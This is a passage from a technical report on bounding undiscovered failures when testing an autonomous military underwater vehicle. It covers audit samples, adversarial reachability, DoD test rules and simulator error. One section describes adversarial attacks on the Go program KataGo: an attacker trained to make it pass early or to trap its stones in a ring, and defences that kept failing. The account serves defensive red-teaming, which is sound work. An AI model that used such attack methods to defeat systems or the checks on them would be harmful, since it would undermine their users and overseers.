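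The experiments compared the two estimators on eight programs, with 20 repetitions of 24 hours each. The new estimator's median error was one fifth of Good-Turing's, and a tester who used it to decide when to stop would waste one seventh as much time as with Good-Turing. For the database program SQLite, the true discovery probability fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The new estimate fell below that level after 7.2 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate after 356 minutes. The improvement was small for the image library libpng, where the new estimator's error was 95% of Good-Turing's.

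Lee and Böhme switched off the fuzzer's adaptation for these measurements. With adaptation on, one existing estimator, which counts only pieces of code seen once since the fuzzer last kept a new input, was too low by at least a factor of 100 on every program. Another, which averages separate estimates for each stored input, was typically too high by a factor of about 70. Adding the new counting method reduced that to about 33. No estimator in the comparison was accurate enough to rely on in an adaptive search.

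They also replace a count of zero with one. After 5,000 runs in which no region was hit exactly once, this gives an estimate of 1/5,000. That is better than zero, but it is not a 95% bound, because 5,000 uniform runs would miss a region of that size 37% of the time.

Another proposal is to wait until the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice. If S kinds are equally likely, the expected number seen k times after n runs is about S × e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ = n/S. The two expected counts are equal when λ = 2. With 20 kinds, this takes about 40 runs, after which about 5.4 kinds have occurred once, 5.4 twice and 2.7 not at all. From then on, the number seen once is, on average, an upper bound on the number unseen.

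The argument fails when the kinds differ greatly in size. In the running example, if 5,000 uniform runs miss B, no region has exactly one hit and none has exactly two. The two counts are equal and the supposed upper bound is zero, although B has not been found.

In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (February 2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues propose a test of the criterion. They plan to compare adaptive and non-adaptive fuzzing at the point where the counts are equal, using 12 estimators of the total reachable code. They will also generate ten programs whose reachable code is known and fuzz each one 30 times, for 7 to 14 days. The paper is a registered report, which describes the method before the experiments are run, so it contains no results. Until results are available, testers should not rely on the criterion alone.

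### When these methods carry over to failure regions

A method built on code coverage can help to find the end of a failure search only under several conditions.

- **A new failure region must leave a new trace.** The Patriot's clock fault, for example, left none in code coverage. If a run can enter an unseen region without producing anything new in the log, the discovery probability for code does not limit the probability of a new failure.
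- **The runs must come from a fixed distribution.** The tester has to calculate the estimate from uniform runs, for example, and leave out those chosen by the adaptive search.
- **There must be many rare kinds.** In one run on the font library FreeType, Lee and Böhme counted 59 inputs that had reached code no other input reached. In an equally long continuation, 58 inputs reached new code. A vehicle with two failure regions gives a count of zero, one or two, which is too coarse for a useful estimate. Counting sequences of software modes may provide more kinds.
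- **The tester must be able to tell the kinds apart.** A piece of code has a fixed identity, but two failures may or may not belong to the same region. If 500 uniform runs produce 20 failures in A and the tester counts each as a separate kind, Good-Turing gives 4%, which is 400 times the true discovery probability.

Even if every new failure involves newly reached code, most newly reached code contains no bug. On four programs with known crashes, Lee and Böhme's estimator overstated the probability of finding a new bug by average factors of roughly 40 to 350. A very low estimate can therefore justify stopping, but a high one doesn't show that many failures remain.

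### Ending the search with an audit sample

A tester can avoid adaptive bias by deciding when to stop using evidence collected separately from the search. An audit sample provides this evidence. It is a set of runs drawn from one fixed distribution, independently of the search, and the tester uses it to bound what the search missed.

1. End the adaptive search. A plateau rule is good enough for this step, because the claim will rest on the audit. Freeze the software version, the pass/fail rule and the list of known failure regions.
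2. Choose the largest total volume v of missed failures that is acceptable, and calculate the audit size with the hitting formula. For v = 1/1,000 this is 2,995 runs, and for v = 1/10,000 it is 29,956.
3. Draw all the scenarios with a new random seed. Vary every parameter over its full range, including those that the search held fixed.
4. Run every scenario, and check whether each failure belongs to a known region, as when matching the results of two searches. In the running example, about 4% of the audit runs will land in A.
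5. If no failure is new, report with 95% confidence that the total volume of missed failure regions is below 3/n.
6. If any failure is new, resume the adaptive search from it and map the region. Then draw a fresh audit sample.

If an audit of 5,000 runs misses B, the tester reports a bound of 0.0006, which is still correct. The bound covers all missed regions together, so the tester does not need to know how many there are.

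The bound holds even if the adaptive search sampled the space unevenly, because the audit begins only after the search has ended. By then, the missed failure regions have a fixed total volume v. The search affects which regions remain but not where the audit runs land, so the hitting formula still applies.

For the same reason, the uniform runs from the start of the search cannot serve as the audit. Suppose a vehicle has 1,000 failure pockets, each filling a millionth of the space. A first batch of 30,000 uniform runs hits about 30 of them, and the tester adds those to the list. The remaining pockets have a total volume of about 0.00097, and a fresh audit of 30,000 runs would hit about 29 of them. But the first batch now contains no failure outside the list, so reusing it as the audit would give a bound of 3/30,000, or 0.0001, about a tenth of the true value. The Good-Turing estimate works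 well here, because the first batch hits nearly all of its 30 pockets exactly once, which gives an estimate of about 0.00097. It is therefore worth calculating from any uniform batch, and a high value is a good reason to postpone the audit.

### Looking at the audit more than once

A tester may check the results as they arrive, as long as no new failure appears. A claim can be false only if the audit's first 3/v runs all miss a volume v, and the probability of that is 5% however often the tester looks. If the tester stops early, the bound must use the number of runs completed by then.

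Extending an audit after it has found a failure increases the risk of wrongly claiming to have met the target. Suppose the target failure rate is 1/10,000 and one new failure appears in the planned 29,956 runs. With one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.74/n, which falls to the target after about 47,400 total runs. A tester who always allows one extension will wrongly claim to have met the target up to 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Allowing another extension, to about 63,000 total runs with at most two failures, raises this to 9.4%.

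The risk of error also adds up over repeated fresh audits, because each one has up to a 5% chance of missing a failure volume larger than the target. Over five rounds, the chance of a false claim can reach 23% in the worst case. To keep the total below 5%, the tester can decide in advance to allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first audit, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later one. With a target of 1/10,000, the first three audits take about 36,900, 43,800 and 50,700 runs.

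The tester also needs a new audit after each repair. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a defect to a closed door that hides any defects behind it, and argue that their estimate covers the hidden ones automatically. It does so only until the first defect is repaired. If a vehicle collides early in every scenario in A, the tester cannot tell from the audit whether it would also fail later in the mission. Once the developers fix the early collision, a second fault could cause failures in up to 4% of the scenario space. Rerunning the old audit scenarios helps check the repair, but the tester needs new ones to calculate a new bound, because the developers may have used the old failures to make the fix.

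## Ranking unsearched regions by likelihood and by what an adversary can bring about

An audit sample puts an upper limit on how much the search could have missed, but it doesn't show where to use any remaining runs. The tester can rank unsearched regions by how often the vehicle will enter them in service or by how easily an enemy could push the vehicle into them, and for a military vehicle the two rankings can be opposite.

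### The operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each condition occurs in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) argues that any reliability assessment should model it explicitly. If p(x) is the probability density of scenario x in service, then

probability that a mission fails = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all failing scenarios

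In the running example the profile is uniform, so pocket B's volume is also the probability that a mission enters it, 1 in 10,000. For a real vehicle the two usually differ. If the current were in B's band in 30% of missions instead of 10%, 3 missions in 10,000 would enter B, although its volume would be the same.

Testers can estimate a profile from mission logs, tide and weather records, mission plans and operators' judgement. Logs are of little use for rare conditions, because a condition that appears in none of 300 logged missions could still occur in about 1% of future ones. Combinations are even harder to estimate from logs, since B's four conditions would occur together only 0.03 times on average in 300 missions. The tester therefore has to estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply them, which assumes that the conditions are independent. Suppose long missions both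 drain the battery and make a late GPS loss more likely, so that the battery is in B's band in half the missions where the GPS loss is too. B then arises in 5 missions in 10,000, five times as often as the tester would estimate by multiplying.

If the tester draws the audit scenarios from the operational profile, the audit directly bounds the probability that a mission meets an undiscovered failure. A uniform audit bounds only the volume of undiscovered failure regions. The tester can convert this to a mission bound by working out how many times more common each scenario is in service than in the audit, then multiplying the volume bound by the largest of these ratios. If the largest ratio is 20, a volume bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes a mission bound of 1 in 500. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites a method by Bishop and Povyakalo for deriving a conservative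 bound when the test and operational profiles differ.

To rank unsearched regions by likelihood, the tester multiplies three estimates for each one: how often missions enter it, how likely it is to contain a failure, and how much damage that failure would do. The failure search by Parashar and colleagues partly follows this approach, because it favours realistic scenarios. It chooses them from a fixed collection, which in two of their four tasks came from recorded road driving. A search limited to recordings cannot select a scenario that nobody has recorded, even if an adversary could easily create it.

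### What an opponent can set

Adversarial reachability is how easily an opponent can bring about the conditions in a region. It depends on which parameters the opponent can set, how accurately and at what cost, and on what the opponent knows about the vehicle. The table gives assumptions for the running example.

| Parameter | Can an opponent set it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| x1, current | No | The opponent can measure it and wait |
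| x2, density of obstacles | Not in this example | Laying enough obstacles would be slow and easy to notice |
| x5, bearing of the second vessel | Yes | A boat and a rough idea of the vehicle's position |
| x6, time at which GPS is lost | Yes | A jammer within range |
| x7, battery level | No | The opponent can guess it from how long the mission has lasted |

An opponent who steers the second vessel can fix x5 in B's band. This raises the probability that all four conditions hold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because only the other three are left to chance. If the opponent also times the GPS loss, only the current and battery level are left to chance, and the probability is 1 in 100.

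We can compare B with another unsearched box, C, which requires x1, x2 and x7 each to lie in a band 0.1 wide. C contains no failures, but the tester doesn't know that yet.

| Box | By chance | Opponent steers the vessel | Opponent also times the GPS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the tester ranks by likelihood, C comes first by a factor of ten. Against an opponent with both a boat and a jammer, B comes first by the same factor. Against an opponent with only a boat, B and C rank equally.

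These figures assume that the opponent knows where B's bands are. An opponent who picks bearings and jamming times at random still causes a failure in only 1 mission in 10,000. But an opponent with a copy of the vehicle's software and a simulator can search for B as easily as the tester can.

An opponent can also choose when to act. If they attack only when the current is in B's band, 1 attack in 10 succeeds. The share of all missions that fail is still 1 in 100, but the opponent needs far fewer attacks for each success. If poor control means the jammer hits the right time window only half the time, the share of missions that fail drops to 1 in 200.

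### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides unusually good evidence that an opponent can reach a region that ordinary use almost never enters. KataGo, a freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but could not see the network's weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass.

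The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the protected version and got a different attacker, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

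KataGo plays better with more visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans, yet the ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

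The attacker was otherwise a weak player and lost to human amateurs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

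An opponent may not need a copy of the exact target. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Humans who understood its strategy adapted it and beat several other programs.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

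Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For nine rounds, an attacker looked for weaknesses in a copy of KataGo, and KataGo trained against them. They also built a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network was the cause of the weaknesses. The table shows the results, including one from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

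| Target | Visits per move | Newly trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after training on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table used some form of ring. An entirely new attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. The defences did make some attacks harder. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, one attacker won 91.5% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. A network that mixes both designs, similar to the one in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), is more robust but still vulnerable,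 according to Tseng and colleagues.

Tseng and colleagues found that training against a fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding the attack, but the defended programs could not withstand an attacker that kept learning. Similarly, a vehicle that passes every scenario on an old list of attacks may fail when an opponent varies those attacks slightly.

These win rates end with the May 2024 version, and the news reports from 2026 add no comparable measurements. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He started with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report describes the deciding game as a quiet contest over territory, so it is better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength than of its weakness to the ring attack. The expert on Wang and colleagues' team had beaten KataGo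 years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to do so. In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a live stream that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing badly, even after giving them nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported his remark but no test of it.

### How a military vehicle differs from a Go program

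Several differences make a vehicle harder to attack than KataGo.

- **Access.** The Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy. A military opponent may have only a captured vehicle, an export version or observations of past missions.
- **Control.** A Go player places each stone exactly where they want it. An opponent at sea cannot set the current or the battery level, and their boat and jammer are imprecise.
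- **Cost of failure.** A lost training game costs only computing time, while a failed approach in the water can reveal the boat's position and intentions.
- **Alternatives.** An opponent who can get close enough to exploit pocket B may find it easier to ram the vehicle or catch it in a net.

Other differences favour the opponent. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, whereas an opponent looking for B needs to search only eight parameters. The opponent also needs to succeed only on the missions that matter to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the reported win rates cannot be used as estimates for a vehicle. The results do show that years of ordinary use without a particular failure are weak evidence that an opponent cannot cause it.

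### Arguments for each ranking

Ranking by likelihood makes sense for reducing accidents on a limited budget. In 10,000 missions without an opponent, region A causes about 400 failures and pocket B one. The tester also has some evidence about frequencies from mission logs, but may have to guess an enemy's equipment and knowledge. If the tester assumes an opponent who can set every parameter, that opponent can reach every failure region with certainty, so ranking regions by what the opponent can bring about no longer separates them.

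The argument for ranking by reachability is that an opponent can change how often each failure occurs. Once the opponent learns about B, its past rate of 1 in 10,000 no longer predicts its future rate. An attacker needs only one route that the defence doesn't cover. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a long cycle in which researchers defended models against known attacks and others then found new attacks.

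The disagreement is largely about whether an opponent can find the failure before the developers fix it. An opponent who can practice on a copy of the system probably can, so reachability deserves more weight. If the opponent can learn only from real encounters, finding a small region like B may take thousands of attempts, and likelihood is the better guide.

### Combining the two rankings

If the tester can estimate how many missions will meet an opponent, one formula covers both views. Let h be the share of missions with an opponent who knows about B and controls both the vessel and the GPS loss. The probability that a mission enters B is then

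(1 − h) × 1/10,000 + h × 1/100

This exceeds C's 1 in 1,000 when h is above 1/11, or about 9%. The weakness of this approach is that h may rise once the opponent learns that the attack works.

A tester who cannot estimate h can give each ranking its own budget, so that neither takes all the runs. Runs for the likelihood budget come from the operational profile. For the other budget, the tester takes the worst case over the parameters an opponent controls and averages over the rest:

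worst-case risk = largest value, over all settings a, of P(failure | opponent chooses a)

In the running example, the tester could divide x5 and x6 into ten intervals each, which gives 100 settings, and draw the other six parameters from the profile. If B's bands line up with the intervals, one setting has a 1% chance per run of a failure in B. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure, the tester needs 299 runs per setting, or 29,900 in all. The tester should leave out failures in known regions, because A's 4% would otherwise make B's 1% hard to see. The highest of 100 estimated rates is likely to be too high by chance, so the tester should confirm the worst setting's rate with fresh runs.

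That total is almost the same as the 29,956 uniform runs needed to hit B. An opponent's control makes B more important to find but no easier to hit. It also makes smaller regions worth finding. If the tester wants to detect a failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 missions at the opponent's best setting, its failure region may fill only 1/100,000 of the space, and finding it would then take about 300,000 runs.

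A red team, a group that plays the opponent, can find attacks that the tester's list of parameters leaves out. It should have the access a real enemy could plausibly obtain. It should also use automated search as well as human experts, since years of human play had not exposed KataGo's weakness. The tester should record how many runs the team needed to cause its first failure, as a rough measure of the effort an attack takes. After each repair, the team should adapt its attack, not only repeat the old one. Finding new attacks can take most of the computing budget. In the nine-round Go experiment, it took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

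### When the profile is wrong

A profile from one theatre of operations can be badly wrong in another. Suppose a combination of current and water depth occurs in 1 in 1,000 missions in home waters but in half of those in a new theatre. The tester has run 29,956 scenarios from the home profile without a new failure, which bounds the undiscovered failure rate at 1 in 10,000. Only about 30 of those runs had that combination. Because it is 500 times as common in the new theatre, the bound there rises to 500/10,000, or 5%.

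Reweighting the old runs to match the new profile cannot recover the lost information. The 30 relevant runs would carry about half the total weight, so the effective sample size would be only about 120. If the home profile left out a condition, the old audit provides no bound for it. Long running times were such a condition for the Patriot battery at Dhahran.

A uniform audit is less sensitive to such a change because it covers the full range of every parameter regardless of past use. The tester should also save each run's parameter values and the profile that produced them. When the vehicle moves to a new theatre, they can see which conditions have too few runs and test those first. They should also review the list of parameters an opponent controls. If the new opponent has a jammer and the previous one had only a boat, B becomes ten times as easy to bring about.

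## Reporting what was not searched

The officials who decide whether a vehicle enters service rarely see the run logs. They need to know how often the vehicle fails in known conditions, how often it could still fail in conditions nobody has found, and what the testers left out. US military rules require evidence that a system performs reliably, but they set no limit on undiscovered failures. The test team therefore has to state one and the conditions under which it holds.

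### What the US rules require

The main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an adapting enemy and that its failures are rare and limited in effect. This means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target.

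The directive specifies no confidence level or acceptable failure rate. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Testers must analyse unanticipated behaviour, but they don't have to list the conditions they left untested. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to an unarmed version of the underwater vehicle in the running example.

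The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems in more detail. Operational testing checks how well a system works in realistic use. Test organisations must define the operational space and develop a "rationale for system performance across the full space", which comes close to requiring a completeness claim. They must also decide what counts as adequate testing, choosing both the measure and the target. One measure the manual suggests is whether the test data contain the same combinations of features as the operational environment.

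The manual also requires test data that developers never see, which serves much the same purpose as an audit sample. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it has no procedures for a vehicle whose steering network learned by trial and error.

Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102 require simulators used as evidence to be verified, validated and accredited (officially accepted for a particular use). For simulated test environments, Manual 5000.101 focuses this process on how faithfully they represent the system and its surroundings. Test reports follow Instruction 5000.98, the parent policy for operational testing described in DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. Manual 5000.101 itself does not require a report to give an upper limit on failures in untested conditions.

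According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, the department's instructions and manuals set out what it requires, while its guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development. A team can use it to choose methods, but following it does not show how much a search has missed.

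### Changes to the rules and the reviewers

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending.

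Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortens testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defense bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law and require the department to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Because the rules are changing, a test report should name the version of each rule the team followed.

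The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves operational test plans for major programs and judges whether the autonomous weapons under the office's oversight have met the testing standards. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number. The Pentagon's separate AI oversight office is 70% understaffed, according to an audit described in Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

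A small staff can still check a claim if the test team supplies the audit scenarios, random seeds, software and verdicts. If a reviewer repeats 59 randomly chosen audit runs and gets the recorded verdict every time, they have 95% confidence that at least 95% of the recorded verdicts are reproducible.

### A model statement

Suppose that the search in the running example has found only region A, and that an audit of 30,000 fresh random runs finds no failure outside it. The team could report:

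> The vehicle failed in 1,200 of 30,000 simulated missions (4.0%). Every failure was in region A, where current strength and obstacle density both exceed 0.8. If any other single failure region accounted for at least 1 in 10,000 missions, these runs had at least a 95% chance of hitting it. The runs do not rule out smaller regions, failures that the simulator cannot reproduce, or failures that depend on conditions we did not vary.

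The same audit also gives 95% confidence that the total probability of all missed regions is below 1 in 10,000, by the calculation used for deciding when to stop.

Decision-makers may find it easier to think in failures per year. If 50 vehicles each make 200 missions a year, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per mission means an average of one failure a year from undiscovered regions, compared with about 400 from region A. Decision-makers would have to deal with A first, by repairing the fault or keeping the vehicles out of those conditions.

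The team could issue the same statement with pocket B still undiscovered, because an audit of this size misses B 5% of the time.

The statement also needs a list of its conditions. The table gives example entries.

| Condition | Example entry | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters varied | x1 to x8, each from 0 to 1 | Values outside these ranges |
| Parameters fixed | Water at 10 °C; sonar working throughout; reason for each choice | Failures that need colder water or a sonar fault |
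| Sampling distribution | Uniform and independent | Missions in which some combinations are more common, including those an opponent brings about |
| Simulator | Version, settings and accredited use | Physical effects that the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Vehicle software | Version number and neural network weights | Every other version |
| Pass/fail rule | The vehicle completes its mission and hits nothing | Harm that the rule does not measure, such as entering a forbidden area |
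| Invalid runs | Number, causes and treatment | Conditions in which the simulator failed to produce a valid mission |

### Three misleading phrasings

The audit does not support the claim "No further failures exist," because it could easily have missed a small region. It had about a 22% chance of missing a region that random runs hit with probability 1 in 20,000, and about a 74% chance if that probability was 1 in 100,000. A correct version is "We found no failure outside region A in 30,000 random runs. With 95% confidence, undiscovered failures affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulated missions."

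A claim of **"100% coverage"** is unclear unless the team states what it counted. With ten bins per parameter, the 30,000 runs almost certainly cover all 2,800 bin combinations for two parameters, but they miss about 35,000 of the 700,000 combinations for four. An accurate report would say that the runs covered every pair of parameter bins and about 95% of the four-way combinations.

The team should also count the conditions the simulator actually produced. In one experiment, *WM-Cov* made 360 requests to a generative driving simulator. Only 304 led to fully realised test evidence, and the other 56 led to partly realised evidence. A coverage figure calculated from the requests would have hidden the shortfall.

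**"The vehicle completed 130,000 simulated missions."** Suppose 100,000 of these missions came from the adaptive search and 30,000 from the audit. Only the audit runs support the 1 in 10,000 limit. A correct version would be, "After an adaptive search of 100,000 runs, we drew 30,000 independent runs from the stated distribution. All produced valid missions, and none failed outside region A."

If the simulator had produced only 304 of every 360 requested scenarios, the audit would contain about 25,300 usable runs. If the losses were random, its chance of hitting a region with probability 1 in 10,000 would fall from 95% to 92%. But if the simulator never placed the second vessel correctly, the audit could not hit pocket B.

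### Why the figure does not cover simulator errors

The 95% figure accounts only for chance in which scenarios the audit draws. If the simulator wrongly reports success in some region, repeated runs there will give the same wrong answer.

*SimFusion*, published in November 2026, measured how often a simulator that needs little computation disagrees with a more detailed one. The simpler simulators gave the driving software the exact positions of other road users and used simplified vehicle physics. The detailed ones used more realistic physics and, in some tests, modelled the car's sensors. Across 592 scenarios, the two kinds of simulator gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

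Most of this agreement came from scenarios that passed in both simulators. The less detailed simulator detected only 11.3% of the failures that the detailed one found for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and 25.4% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. The paper is inconsistent about whether missed failures or false alarms were more common. If its figures for the two are swapped, the detection rates drop to 6.5% and 9.3%.

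*SimFusion* uses a classifier to predict whether a simpler simulator and a detailed one will agree on a scenario. Its search used the simpler simulator only when the classifier was confident enough that they would agree. The researchers later took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the emergency-braking tests, 20% of the sample failed, and in the FrenetiX tests 16% did. The paper gives no sample size with these percentages, so their margin of error is unclear. The scenarios also came from a search for dangerous situations, so the share among random missions is probably lower.

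Errors of this size would greatly weaken the audit. Suppose the simulator reproduces only 11.3% of the real failures within each region, scattered at random. The chance that 30,000 runs reveal a region with probability 1 in 10,000 then falls from 95% to 29%. If the simulator omits the cause of a failure, the chance of finding that failure is zero however many runs the team makes.

The team can estimate this error by rerunning a random sample of passing audit scenarios in a more detailed simulator. If 299 reruns all pass, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passing scenarios would fail in the detailed simulator. This limit is about 100 times the audit's own, so the team should report it separately. Trials in the water also test the detailed simulator, but they are expensive. After ten randomly chosen trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident only that the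 real vehicle fails in fewer than 26% of such scenarios.

It may be better to run the whole audit in the detailed simulator. In *SimFusion*'s experiments, the less detailed simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones. At the detailed simulators' average speeds, including search overhead, 30,000 runs on one machine would take about 10 days for emergency braking and 111 days for FrenetiX. The runs are independent, so a team can divide them among several machines.

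### Changes that void the statement

The audit tests one version of the software in one simulator. If either changes, part of the evidence can still be valid, but the team has to show which part.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | New work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that affects only a known tenth of scenarios | Old runs in the other nine tenths | 3,000 fresh random runs in the affected tenth |
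| Retrained neural network, or new steering code used in every mission | None for the new version | New search and full audit |
| New pass/fail rule | All runs, if the team saved the necessary measurements | Score the saved runs again |
| Maximum current raised by 25% | Old runs within the previous range | 6,000 random runs in the added range |
| A fixed parameter now varies | Results at its old value only | New search and full audit with the parameter varying |
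| New simulator version | Results for the old simulator only | Compare the two versions, then run a full audit |
| New operating area | The limit on the volume of missed regions, if the old ranges still cover all conditions | Recalculate the limit for the new mission profile, or draw a new audit from it |

The patch needs only 3,000 new runs because they replace the roughly 3,000 old ones in the affected tenth. Every part of the space then has the same density of valid runs as before, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 still holds. This works only if the patch cannot change the outcome anywhere else. To check this, engineers can trace which scenarios use the changed code, then run the saved audit scenarios on both versions with the same random seeds. If behaviour differs outside the affected tenth, the tracing was wrong.

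The Defense Department's directive also requires that once a weapon has passed its initial operational test, any change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers have to identify new operating states, and DOT&E can direct additional tests for each new or revised one. Changes to the possible transitions between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. This is sensible because a new transition can create a failure that no earlier run could have shown.

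A modified weapon needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The audit statement has a stricter condition. The old figure does not automatically apply to a new version, because even a small patch can create a new failure region.

After an update, the team can proceed as follows.

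1. List every change to the code, network weights, operating states, parameter ranges and simulator.
2. Rerun the known failures and the saved audit scenarios on the old and new versions, and compare behaviour as well as verdicts.
3. Start a new adaptive search from the scenarios where behaviour changed, and add fresh uniform runs over the full space.
4. When the search ends, draw a new audit sample for every part of the space that the update could affect.
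5. Issue a new statement with the new version numbers, and withdraw the old one for the updated vehicle.

An existing search program can save time in step 3. Sitorus and colleagues trained a program to steer several ships towards collisions with a vessel under test. They report that the program could still work after a different version of the collision-avoidance software was installed on the vessel. But a program trained on the old software may keep returning to the kinds of failure it learned from that software, so the fresh uniform runs are still necessary.

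As with repeated audits during a search, the risk of a false statement adds up over successive versions. To keep the total risk below 5% over a year of monthly updates, each audit would need about 54,800 runs instead of 30,000.
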